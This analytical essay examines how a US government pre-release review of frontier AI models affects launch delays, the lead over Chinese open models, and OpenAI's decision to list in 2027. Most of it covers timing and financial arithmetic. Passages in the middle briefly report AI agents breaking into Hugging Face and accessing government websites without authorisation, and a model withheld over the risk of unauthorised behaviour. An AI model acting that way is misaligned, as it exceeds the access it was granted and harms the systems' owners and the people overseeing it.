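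The June order allows for a longer wait, because its window of up to 30 days comes before trusted partners get the model. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues expect a narrower release to partners to follow that window, rather than an immediate public launch. If GPT-5.6 had been ready on 26 June, spent the full 30 days with the government, and then gone to partners for 13 days, the public would have got it on 8 August, 43 days late. It would have been the newest model for 26 days instead of 69, a loss of 62%.

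This calculation assumes that the next model is released on schedule. If the government reviewed every flagship for the same length of time, the next one would be late too, and each model would again have its full 69 days before the next one came out. Customers would get every model 43 days later than they might have, but that delay would not grow with each release.

Pre-release review would reduce the number of flagship models OpenAI releases each year if the company could not start on one model until it had released the last. A 69-day cycle produces about five flagships a year, and adding 43 days to each cycle would cut that to about three. This is an extreme case, because developers normally train the next model while they sell the current one. However, the August framework reportedly limits employees' access to a model during the government's 30 days. If that limit covers the developer's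 own researchers, they could not make full use of the new model in building the next one. Such use is already important. OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising GPT-6 Astra's training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### Why the real delay can be shorter

Review delays a launch only if the company would otherwise have launched sooner. OpenAI still had work to do on GPT-5.6 when the preview began. It had hired outside experts to attack the model's safeguards by hand, and said in June that they would continue during the preview. Roytburg and Nolan reported that this testing would last two more weeks before the launch. Two weeks from 26 June is 10 July, a day after the actual release.

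If OpenAI needed those tests before a wide release, the government's request barely delayed the model. But Altman's remark that the company had been planning an open launch suggests that OpenAI would have put the model on sale and continued testing it afterwards. The request therefore probably delayed public access by 13 days, though OpenAI used the time for work it had to do anyway.

The government can also run its tests while the company runs its own. If both start on the same day, the government's tests delay the launch only by the number of days they run past the company's. Private security testers got GPT-5.6 on 3 June, 23 days before the planned launch. A 30-day government window starting that day would have closed on 3 July, adding 7 days instead of 30. After a 13-day partner preview, the public would have had the model on 16 July, 20 days later than planned.

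The table shows the share of a flagship's time as the newest model that it would lose in each case. The shares are based on the 69 days between GPT-5.6's planned launch and GPT-6 Astra, and the 75 days between the two Astra flagships.

| Case | Delay (*d*) | Share lost if *T* = 69 | Share lost if *T* = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner preview only, as with GPT-5.6 | 13 days | 19% | 17% |
| Full government window, then wide release | 30 days | 43% | 40% |
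| Full window, then partner preview | 43 days | 62% | 57% |
| The same, with the window opening 23 days before the planned launch | 20 days | 29% | 27% |

The last row is closer to what happened in June than the third row is. OpenAI had been showing officials its plans and the model's abilities for about a month before the preview, and as far as outsiders know, those meetings did not delay the launch. Thirty days is also a maximum, so officials could finish sooner.

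Future delays may be harder to measure. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider including the 30-day window in their release plans, and customers to prepare for possible delays. Once a company includes the window in its schedule, it will launch on the planned date and *d* will look like zero, even if the public waits just as long.

### Why officials want a nearly finished model

The government has made it harder for companies to start the review window early. At the White House meetings on 4 August, officials encouraged them to share models as close to public release as possible, instead of early versions, according to Axios.

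Axios does not give their reasons, but the likely ones are practical. Developers keep training a model and adjusting its safeguards until shortly before launch. Testers given an early version could miss an ability that appears later, or spend days on a weakness that the company is already fixing. Early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that the new models got stuck in loops or stopped before finishing a task, and OpenAI thought that some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements, according to Keverenge. A government tester working on the same version would have missed those improvements too, and could also have missed a late change that made the model worse.

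A model is nearly finished only towards the end of development, so the government's review can overlap with less of the company's own testing. If a model reaches that state ten days before its planned launch, a full 30-day review window delays the launch by at least 20 days. The reported limits on employees' access could lengthen the delay if they cover the developer's own testers, because the company might have to pause its testing during the review.

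Officials could reduce the conflict by using an early version of the model to prepare their tests, then running them in less time on the final one. The order leaves room for this because it lets developers ask, while a model is still under development, whether it is covered. It is not publicly known whether the August framework provides for two stages.

### The lead over Chinese open models

The August framework leaves out open models, so a developer in China can publish one without waiting for US review. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale on 3 December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

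GPT-5.6's 13-day preview equals about a seventh of a three-month lead. A 43-day delay would equal nearly half, which makes the objection about competition hard to dismiss if the government uses the full procedure.

But these fractions probably overstate the loss. Raschka compares models that people can use, and a model under review already exists. Its developer may be able to use it internally, depending on how strict the limits on staff turn out to be. Some competitors also catch up by distillation, which they cannot easily begin until the stronger model is available to them, so a delay to the American release would delay them too. As with *T*, a delay of the same length for every model would reduce the lead once, not with each release.

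Open models also seem to be further behind in hacking, the ability that prompted the review. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that they were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. A 43-day delay is less than a quarter of that gap.

The same gap limits what a review can do for security. Once an open model can do what GPT-5.6 does, anyone can download and run it without OpenAI's filters or account checks. On these estimates, that happens within about three to seven months, whether or not the government examined the closed model first. A 13-day preview adds little to the time defenders have to patch their systems before then. It helps most in the first days after a launch, when the new closed model is the best tool an attacker could get.

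A 13-day wait therefore seems too short to do much harm to the American lead or to give defenders much extra time. A 43-day wait would have a substantial commercial cost. It would also bring a larger security benefit, but only if the organisations with early access had enough staff to use it.

### Delays that OpenAI and Anthropic chose

OpenAI soon slowed a model down without a known request from the government. By 7 August, it had said that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra and was slowing its development, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). It released the model 27 days later, after more safety testing, as the first it had rated "Critical" for hacking.

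OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages, first to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, then to paying customers over the following days. The public version refuses some advanced security work, such as writing a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI planned to offer a less restricted version through Daybreak in the following weeks. The staged release was much like the GPT-5.6 preview, except that OpenAI seems to have chosen the organisations itself. It is therefore very unlikely that OpenAI's objection in June was to staged releases in general.

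OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra does not mention a US government review. This omission is weak evidence that no review took place, because OpenAI's safety reports on GPT-5.6 did not mention CAISI's tests either. If officials had the model from 7 August, a full 30-day window would have added at most three days to the delay OpenAI had already chosen.

The next delay was longer. On 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' security concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The next flagship came 50 days after the announcement, which is longer than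 the 43 days of a full government window and a partner preview combined. GPT-6.1 Astra apparently never went on sale, since Rojas treats GPT-6 Astra as the new flagship's predecessor. The original launch date for GPT-6.1 Astra is not public, so the actual delay could be shorter or longer than 50 days.

Both companies also delayed training, which affects later models rather than one ready to sell. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also suspended the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

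A training delay at one company may do little to slow the field. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days. A pre-release review has little effect on when an ability first exists and changes only who can use it first.

These decisions weaken the claim that a leading developer cannot tolerate a wait of a few weeks. Altman had objected to the June limit, but by late September he had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, according to Beaumont. OpenAI chose to delay GPT-6.1 Astra, but it was under a good deal of pressure by then. Its models had broken into Hugging Face, its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet Trump the day after it announced the delay.

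A company that delays its own model still has an advantage over one that waits for officials, because it sets the standard and decides when the model has met it. A developer outside the August briefing had neither the standard nor a reliable date. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered. Such a developer could not tell whether to allow no extra time, 30 days or 43 days when planning a winter release.

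## The arguments for listing in 2026 and for waiting until 2027

OpenAI could have raised a great deal of money by listing in 2026, but it would have had to publish its accounts during a year of heavy losses. Altman leaned towards 2026, and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, towards 2027. OpenAI chose the later date, and in early December it was reportedly aiming for the first half of 2027. Anthropic had already listed, and OpenAI was struggling to fill a private funding round.

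### What an early listing offered

OpenAI needed capital, above all for computing. The Information reported in July that the company had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). In February OpenAI had told investors that it aimed to spend a total of about $600 billion on computing by 2030 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). The two sums may cover different contracts and years, but each is about five times the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March. SpaceX's IPO raised $75 billion in one sale. Once listed, OpenAI could also have sold more shares or used them to pay for acquisitions.

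Listing first would have given OpenAI some influence over how investors judge AI companies. In June none of the leading American developers whose main business is selling AI models had listed. The first to list would choose which figures to emphasise, and investors would probably ask the next company for the same ones. This mattered because, of the two likely candidates, OpenAI had built its business around consumers, while Anthropic had done best with companies that bought its coding tools and agents. Dina (2026) noted in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that waiting until 2027 risked leaving the choice to Anthropic.

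Waiting also carried the risk that investors would be less keen on AI by the time OpenAI was ready to sell shares. Shares in SoftBank, which expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell by as much as 13% on the June reports of a delay, and shares in Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley slipped too.

Few details are known about Altman's preference for speed. SiliconANGLE, summarising The New York Times, reported that he had leaned towards moving sooner than Friar wanted. Earlier in June he had told staff to expect a listing "within the next year", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026). That period ran until June 2027, so it covered both an autumn listing and most of the window that OpenAI was reportedly aiming for in December.

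### What Friar and the advisers were worried about

According to the Times report, Friar pointed to OpenAI's heavy cash burn (the amount by which its spending exceeds the cash it takes in), its computing commitments and the demands of public reporting. These concerns make one another worse. OpenAI has promised to pay for computing years ahead, so it needs revenue to keep growing quickly and has to raise money whenever revenue falls short. A listed company publishes its results every quarter, and one slow quarter could push down the share price just when OpenAI needed to sell more shares.

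OpenAI also became wary of weak demand from retail investors, the individuals who buy shares for themselves, after SpaceX's shares jumped on their debut and then lost most of the gain. Two weeks of trading in a company that mostly builds rockets is thin evidence about demand for OpenAI's shares. But a sale as large as SpaceX's needs a very large number of buyers, and OpenAI would have been asking many of the same people for money a few months later.

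The advisers' reported choice, between $1 trillion in 2027 and less than that sooner, is easier to assess with some arithmetic. If investors value a company at *V* before a sale and it raises *R*, the new shareholders own *R*/(*V* + *R*) of it. Suppose OpenAI wanted to raise $75 billion, as SpaceX did:

| Valuation before the sale | Share of OpenAI sold to raise $75 billion |
|---|---|
| $750 billion | 9.1% |
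| $1 trillion | 7.0% |
| $1.25 trillion | 5.7% |

Listing at $1 trillion instead of $750 billion would have left the existing owners with about an extra 2.1% of the company, worth some $23 billion at the higher price. That is only about half of what OpenAI was expected to burn in 2026. The March investors had bought in at $852 billion, so Altman's $1 trillion floor was higher than it needed to be to protect earlier backers from a loss.

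In June, Altman made a separate argument that rapid progress in AI could make it better for OpenAI to stay private. OpenAI had hinted at something similar in its notice of 8 June. A private company can delay a product or spend heavily on research without defending the effect on its next quarterly results. But this argument doesn't favour 2027 over 2026. If AI keeps advancing quickly, the argument will apply just as well next year, and OpenAI will have larger bills to pay.

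### Whether OpenAI could afford to wait

OpenAI has been able to list since October 2025, when it finished converting its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to press reports at the time, it might file in the second half of 2026, and investors might value it at as much as $1 trillion. OpenAI closed the $122 billion round on 31 March 2026. The $1 trillion figure was eight months old when the advisers discussed it in June.

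Friar argued in August that this money gave the company flexibility over timing. The latest figures allow a rough check of that claim. Most of them are in Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), which draws on reports in the Financial Times and The Information. OpenAI's accounts are still confidential, so none of its 2026 figures comes from published, audited results.

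| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Annualised revenue at the end of September 2026 | $50 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026, including pay in shares | About $13.5 billion |
| Revenue for 2026, estimate | $35 billion |
| Revenue for 2027, projection | $105 billion |
| Cash burn for 2026, projection | Up to $45 billion |
| Cash burn for 2027, projection | $40 billion |

On these numbers, Friar was right, at least for the next year. OpenAI would burn about $85 billion over 2026 and 2027, less than the $122 billion it raised in March. But the $122 billion was "committed capital", so some of it may have been due to arrive later or only if certain conditions were met.

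OpenAI's plan for 2027 leaves little room for a revenue shortfall. The company projects $105 billion in revenue and a cash burn of $40 billion, which implies spending of roughly $145 billion, compared with about $80 billion in 2026. If revenue were a fifth lower than projected and spending stayed the same, the burn would be $61 billion. This calculation is approximate because it treats revenue as cash and combines figures from two news reports. Still, it shows why a company with tens of billions in the bank was looking for more money within six months.

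Investors also had trouble establishing how large OpenAI's revenue was. Annualised revenue is a recent period's revenue, usually a month's, scaled up to a full year. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave investors an annualised figure of $50 billion in September, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. Deutscher describes the lower figure as "net", so part of the gap may come from a change in what OpenAI counted. AI stocks fell when the Financial Times reported the gap on 8 October.

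Even the growth rate is unclear. Deutscher writes that the $50 billion was 77% higher than a year before, while Radar Digital reports OpenAI as saying that annualised revenue grew by more than 70% during the third quarter. Both accounts imply a starting point of about $28 billion, but Deutscher's dates it to September 2025 and Radar Digital's to June 2026. Radar Digital's account fits more easily with full-year revenue of $35 billion. It also fits the November statement by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that growth had slowed in the first half of the year and picked up after the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol.

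### How 2026 dropped out of the plan

In late June OpenAI had not set a date for its IPO or held the investor meetings that usually come before one, according to a CNBC report that Dina cites. The first firm statement came at a staff meeting in August, when Friar said OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if its business kept growing fast. CNBC reported her remarks from two people familiar with them, and Dina (2026) relayed them in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. Friar also called the IPO "a milestone, another fundraise" and told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first.

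She had reason to reassure them. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had just exceeded OpenAI's for the first time, and Anthropic had made a small operating profit while OpenAI's losses widened. Some of OpenAI's investors were nervous after several executives left, and wanted a clearer view of its finances before it listed.

On 12 September, Altman ruled out listing in 2026. "I would say not 2026," he told Fortune (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said OpenAI had a lot to do first, including work on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and finding out how industry and governments could cooperate. He also called it "an ill-advised moment to go public". *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026), published by Fox Business, described the plans as on hold, which went a little further than his words. He had ruled out only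 2026, and no report said that OpenAI had withdrawn its draft S-1.

Friar, who had wanted to wait, had by now left open the possibility of an early listing, while Altman, who had wanted to move sooner, ruled it out. The June reports had been about valuation, cash and the market, but in September Altman gave safety as his reason. Events had given him grounds for this, including the Hugging Face break-in in July and the "Critical" hacking rating that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra. But in September OpenAI was also telling investors that its revenue was much lower than they had thought, which would have made a listing awkward however safe its models were. Altman may well have meant what he said about safety, but it was also a more comfortable reason to give in public than low revenue.

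At a Wall Street Journal conference in California on 4 November, Brockman repeated that OpenAI expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027, and said that most of its revenue now came from business customers (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The remark about revenue matters for the listing because OpenAI, which had been known for its consumer chatbot, was now describing itself as a company that sells mainly to businesses, a description that had worked for Anthropic.

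### The private round

OpenAI decided not to raise money on the stock market and turned to private investors instead. It described the round to them as an "opportunistic" bridge to a possible IPO. Investors had approached OpenAI first, offering a valuation of $1.2 trillion, but OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion. It pointed to demand for its coding tool, Codex, and to its latest models, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. One person told Bloomberg that the extra money could let OpenAI delay its listing by one or two quarters.

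The terms then got steadily worse for OpenAI:

| Date (2026) | Money sought or raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | Early talks | $1.2 trillion offered, $1.5 trillion wanted |
| September to early October | $30 billion sought | At least $1.4 trillion |
| 22 October | Up to $30 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
| 31 October | $20 billion sought, $11 billion of it secured | $1.25 trillion |
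| 6 November | $11 billion received | $1.25 trillion |
| Early December | Up to $9 billion still to find | $1.25 trillion |

Some investors had objected to $1.4 trillion, according to documents that the Financial Times saw. On 22 October OpenAI asked for signatures by the end of the following week, but it raised only part of the money by then. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026) reported that by 31 October the goal was already $20 billion and OpenAI expected to fall short of it at the first close. The article said an offer to wealthy individuals was meant to help make up the difference.

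Two investors told Reuters that SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, took part in the first close of the funding round (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026). They said OpenAI had originally hoped for a valuation of $1.5 trillion, while the Financial Times put the figure at $1.4 trillion. OpenAI probably wanted $1.5 trillion at first and then formally proposed $1.4 trillion.

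OpenAI's valuation still rose 71% in about seven months, from $730 billion in March to $1.25 trillion, with both figures excluding new investment. OpenAI had asked for too much and had to accept less, but the valuation was still well above the $1 trillion its advisers had associated with 2027.

### Where the December report came from

On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI had moved its listing into the first half of 2027 and had yet to complete its reduced funding round. The article cites no source, but its figures match a Financial Times report of the same day, based on six people familiar with the fundraising. Radar Digital and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, also credit the Financial Times with the new date, so that week's articles count as one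 source. OpenAI's reported reply to the newspaper was about its revenue growth and did not confirm the new date, which still comes only from unnamed people.

EconoTimes presents the date as a shift from an expected listing in 2026, but Altman had already ruled out 2026 in September. The Financial Times narrowed the window to the first half of 2027. Friar and Brockman had said only "2027", so this is the earlier part of the range they had given.

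The round had only partly closed: OpenAI had the $11 billion from November, 55% of its reduced target, and had given investors more time to commit the rest. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had shown interest, and described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. Others complained that OpenAI disclosed too little about its finances. The newspaper was less pessimistic than some articles that repeated its report. It wrote that it was "too soon to say OpenAI has missed its window" to lead the industry, in a passage quoted by The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026).

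### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic completed its IPO on 19 November, later than the September date that seemed possible in August. It sold shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, breaking SpaceX's record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. They closed at just over $97, up 17%, while US share indexes were at seven-month lows, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

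Faisal gives the proceeds as more than $100 billion, which looks too high. The day after the debut, EconoTimes reported the sale of another 147 million shares under an option included in the offering. At $83 each, those would bring the total to about $93.5 billion.

Anthropic had faced a choice like the one OpenAI's advisers described in June, and it took the lower price. Investors had once expected a valuation of about $2 trillion, but by early November that had fallen to $1.5 trillion, and one shareholder reportedly suggested going nearer to $1 trillion. Anthropic sold at about $1.5 trillion. If it could have sold the original shares at the first day's closing price, it would have raised roughly $14 billion more. In return for accepting less, it got at least seven times as much money as OpenAI had received from its private round.

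Anthropic also reported better financial results. Its prospectus showed a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, about 1/24 of OpenAI's reported loss, and revenue more than 12 times that of a year earlier. The prospectus, including the risks Anthropic describes, is now public, while OpenAI's S-1 remains confidential. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI".

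That remark probably overstates how much Anthropic's IPO hurt OpenAI's funding round. OpenAI had lowered its valuation by 22 October and its target by 31 October, almost three weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. The listing may have made it harder to raise the last $9 billion, but it can't have caused the earlier cuts unless investors were already saving money for it.

### Which argument later events favoured

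People who wanted an early listing were right that the market might weaken. By December investors were worried about spending on AI and about tighter regulation after the Democrats' success in the midterm elections, and one told the Financial Times that the "air has come out of the bubble". They were also right that Anthropic might list first and become the company against which OpenAI was judged.

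OpenAI may not have been able to act on either point in time. Anthropic announced its confidential filing on 1 June and began trading 171 days later. At the same pace from its own announcement on 8 June, OpenAI would have reached the market around 26 November, a week after Anthropic and after the fall in AI stocks. To list before October, it would have had to move much faster than Anthropic, despite having weaker accounts and more for the SEC to ask about. If OpenAI had not waited, it would probably have listed in a poor market late in 2026, rather than at the favourable time that critics of the delay tend to imagine.

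The advisers' case for patience over price held up better than it may seem from the December headlines. Investors put in $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation within five months of the discussion about a $1 trillion valuation. This is only modest support for the advisers' case, because the sum is small next to a large IPO and some of it came from backers who were already heavily invested in OpenAI. Private investors can also negotiate terms that buyers on an exchange don't get. It remains unknown whether public investors would have valued OpenAI at $1 trillion in 2026.

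Friar's argument has held up best. Within three months of the June reports, OpenAI had lowered its annualised revenue figure by almost $20 billion. A private company that does this faces difficult questions from its investors, but a newly listed one would have faced a sharp fall in its share price and very likely lawsuits from shareholders. The investors who complained of opacity might draw the opposite lesson, that preparing for a listing would have forced OpenAI to settle on reliable figures earlier. That is a reason to start preparing sooner, which OpenAI could do regardless of when it sold shares.

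Some of this is hindsight. In June nobody outside the company could have known about the revenue correction, and nobody knew that Anthropic would raise a record sum in a falling market. But Friar could see the internal figures, including the slow first half that Brockman later described, so her caution was better informed than the outside commentary. Waiting looks like the better decision for 2026, mainly because OpenAI wasn't ready to report to the public. The case for waiting gets weaker as OpenAI uses up its cash. A listing in the spring of 2027 would probably require audited accounts for the whole of 2026, which would show the faster growth since the summer and its full cost.

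## Whether government review affects the listing

Nothing reported so far links the review of GPT-5.6 to OpenAI's choice of 2027 for its listing. A review could still disrupt a future offering, mainly if officials restricted a model after OpenAI published its S-1 but before it priced the shares. Anthropic faced a much harsher government intervention in June and still listed in November, at a price above its advertised range.

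### Whether the review helped cause the 2027 date

SiliconANGLE and Morningstar attribute the delay to the stock market, OpenAI's finances and the demands of public reporting, and neither mentions the review. But both drew on the same Times report, so they amount to one source, and the people who spoke to the newspaper may not have given every reason.

The order of events is stronger evidence. Friar had favoured 2027 since at least 2025, months before Mythos Preview alarmed officials in April 2026, so the review can't have caused that preference. At most, it could have helped change the mind of Altman, who had wanted to move sooner. The advisers' reported choice concerned valuation. A long dispute with the government might have lowered OpenAI's valuation, but nobody is reported to have raised this.

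The two stories broke on the same day, but in separate reports by The Information and the Times. SiliconANGLE covered both in one article and joined them with "as" in the headline, which suggests a connection, but it didn't claim one in the article.

In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing. If the review had been holding up the listing, OpenAI might have returned to a 2026 date after the wide release on 9 July. The nearest thing to a link between the review and the listing is his remark in September that OpenAI first wanted to find out how industry and governments could cooperate. Relations with the government may therefore have been a minor consideration by then, but the remark is weak evidence about June, 11 weeks earlier, when the reported reasons were financial.

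Anthropic's experience also makes a link less likely. Anthropic submitted its confidential draft on 1 June and lost its two best models to the export-control directive 11 days later. Semafor argued that a company would struggle to go public at nearly $1 trillion while one of its key products was off the market. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook told Morningstar that Anthropic would do better to time its offering to Claude's capabilities and "resolution with the government" than to OpenAI's plans. The dispute may have delayed Anthropic's listing, which came two months later than had seemed possible in August. But Anthropic still listed in 2026, and OpenAI's 13-day preview was a much smaller problem. Anthropic's finances were stronger, though, so it could perhaps withstand a dispute that OpenAI could not.

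### Why SoftBank and Kioxia shares fell

Shares in SoftBank fell by as much as 13% after the June reports. SiliconANGLE reports that Kioxia's shares also fell, but gives no figure. News about either the listing or the government review could have hurt both companies. SoftBank owns a large stake in OpenAI, which would be harder to sell without a listing and worth less if reviews kept slowing OpenAI's products. Kioxia's sales of memory chips depend on OpenAI and its rivals having the money and demand to keep building data centres.

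The timing doesn't separate the effects of the two stories either. SiliconANGLE's article is timestamped 6:48 p.m. New York time, more than an hour before the Tokyo exchange, the main market for both shares, opened. The falls it describes must have come in Tokyo's previous session, which had ended before dawn in New York, or in American trading. Attributing them to one report would require minute-by-minute prices and the exact time each report was published.

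The size of the fall in SoftBank's shares suggests that the postponed listing caused it, rather than the government review. OpenAI's estimated revenue for 2026 is $35 billion, or about $1.25 billion over the 13 days of the limited preview. Losing all of that revenue would have equaled about 0.15% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. A short delay to one model could hardly explain a double-digit fall in the shares of SoftBank, which also has other investments. Investors might have feared years of longer reviews, but they might equally have taken the postponed listing as a sign that OpenAI's finances were worse than they had thought.

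Shares in Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley slipped too. Both banks stood to earn fees from the offering, while the launch date of GPT-5.6 made almost no difference to them. This also suggests that investors were reacting to the listing, although bank shares slip on many days for unrelated reasons.

### How a delayed model would affect an offering

A delay can move revenue from one quarter to the next. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 on 26 June, five days before the end of the second quarter, but the public didn't get the model until the third. Most ChatGPT subscribers would have paid the same monthly fee either way, so the delay mainly affected revenue from new subscriptions and from developers who pay by the token. Investors might mistake the lower revenue for a slowdown if it came in the last quarter before an offering, though few people would notice it in an ordinary quarter.

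Uncertain release dates also make forecasts harder to defend. A company whose shares already trade has some legal protection for forecasts that turn out wrong, if it labelled them as forecasts and added suitable warnings. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 doesn't extend that protection to statements made in an IPO. Companies therefore rarely include forecasts in an S-1, but analysts make their own, and large investors use them to decide what to pay. An analyst who doesn't know whether a flagship model will be released on time, 30 days late or 43 days late has to guess at several weeks of its sales.

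Two SEC rules determine what OpenAI would have to tell investors about the government review. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the text of company filings, requires an S-1 to discuss the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky, and discourages generic warnings that could apply to any company. Item 303 requires management to describe known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. The possibility that officials might delay a model belongs under Item 105. Once a particular delay is likely and large enough to matter, Item 303 applies too.

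Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If an S-1 takes effect without a material fact it needed to include, buyers can sue the company and its banks. A restriction imposed after the public filing may therefore force the company to amend the filing and make sure investors see the new information before they commit their money.

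Amendments to an S-1 are routine in themselves. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October and added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety within about a week, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) on 17 November, the day before it set the price. The cover includes a standard clause that keeps the registration from taking effect until the SEC acts or the company files a further amendment. A company that receives an unexpected government request can use the same clause to delay its registration while it considers how to respond.

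Secrecy is a harder problem, because the government's hacking benchmark is classified and SEC Rule 171 bars classified information from a prospectus. OpenAI could probably disclose that a review was under way and that it might delay a product. But if officials had shared a classified result that made a long restriction likely, OpenAI might know something important to investors that it could not legally disclose. Its lawyers would then have to consider whether the offering could go ahead.

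### A 30-day review that starts during a roadshow

IPO Watch, a newsletter about listings, called the White House's August meeting important because it would settle the framework before Anthropic and OpenAI went public. An offering leaves little time for a full government review. Anthropic, for example, set its price 23 days after publishing its S-1, a shorter period than the 30-day government window. Because it had to wait 15 days after publication before starting its roadshow, the roadshow could have lasted little more than a week.

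Suppose OpenAI follows the same timetable in the spring of 2027. It publishes its S-1 on 5 April and starts the roadshow on 20 April. It plans to set a price on 28 April and launch a new flagship model on 3 May. On 21 April, the second day of the roadshow, the government decides that the model is covered and begins a full 30-day review.

The new model is assumed to add $20 million a day in revenue. OpenAI projects revenue of $105 billion for 2027, or about $26 billion in an average quarter.

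| Case | Launch date | Days on sale before 30 June | Revenue moved out of the quarter | Share of an average quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 3 May | 59 | None | None |
| Full review, then wide release | 21 May | 41 | $360 million | 1.4% |
| Full review, then a 13-day partner preview | 3 June | 28 | $620 million | 2.4% |

These sums are small for a company of OpenAI's size, so a lawyer might argue that they are not material. It would be harder to argue that the government's decision itself is immaterial, because investors would have just heard executives describe the new model and would want to know whether officials might delay its release further.

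OpenAI could amend the S-1 to disclose the review and still price on 28 April, but investors might then ask for a discount. On a $75 billion sale, a 2% discount would cost OpenAI $1.5 billion, more than twice the revenue delayed in the worst case in the table. OpenAI would not recover that money, whereas some of the delayed revenue might arrive in the next quarter.

OpenAI could instead wait for the review to finish, but this would probably delay the listing by longer than the review itself. Under SEC rules, the accounts in an S-1 generally can't be more than about 135 days old, so from mid-May the 2026 accounts would be too old on their own and OpenAI would have to add first-quarter results. The same rule probably explains why Anthropic added its third-quarter results before it set a price. Updating the S-1 and holding a second roadshow could push the listing well into June, near the end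 of OpenAI's reported target window.

OpenAI has a good chance of avoiding all this, because the framework is voluntary and a developer chooses when to submit a model. It could finish a review before publishing the S-1, or hold the new model until after the shares start trading. But it can't plan for an unexpected request like the one in June 2026.

### What Anthropic told investors about the government

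Anthropic's S-1 is the best available guide to how a leading AI developer describes these risks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks. Companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so the length alone is unremarkable. A warning in an S-1 is a sign that lawyers thought the company might need it, but it is weak evidence of how likely the event is.

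Anthropic cited the White House's framework for AI models before deployment, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also described its own process, in which a team tests each model for abilities that could help hackers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that Anthropic told investors its assessments might lead it to delay a release, restrict access or keep a model from general use. A shareholder who later complained about such a delay would have read that warning before buying the shares.

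**Export controls.** Reuters saw Anthropic's prospectus more than three weeks before it was published. In that version, Anthropic described the June directive and warned that similar actions could follow (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It said these could significantly harm its reputation whatever the final outcome. The public filing still listed the return of export controls as a risk. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that future orders or laws could limit where it deployed its models and whom it served.

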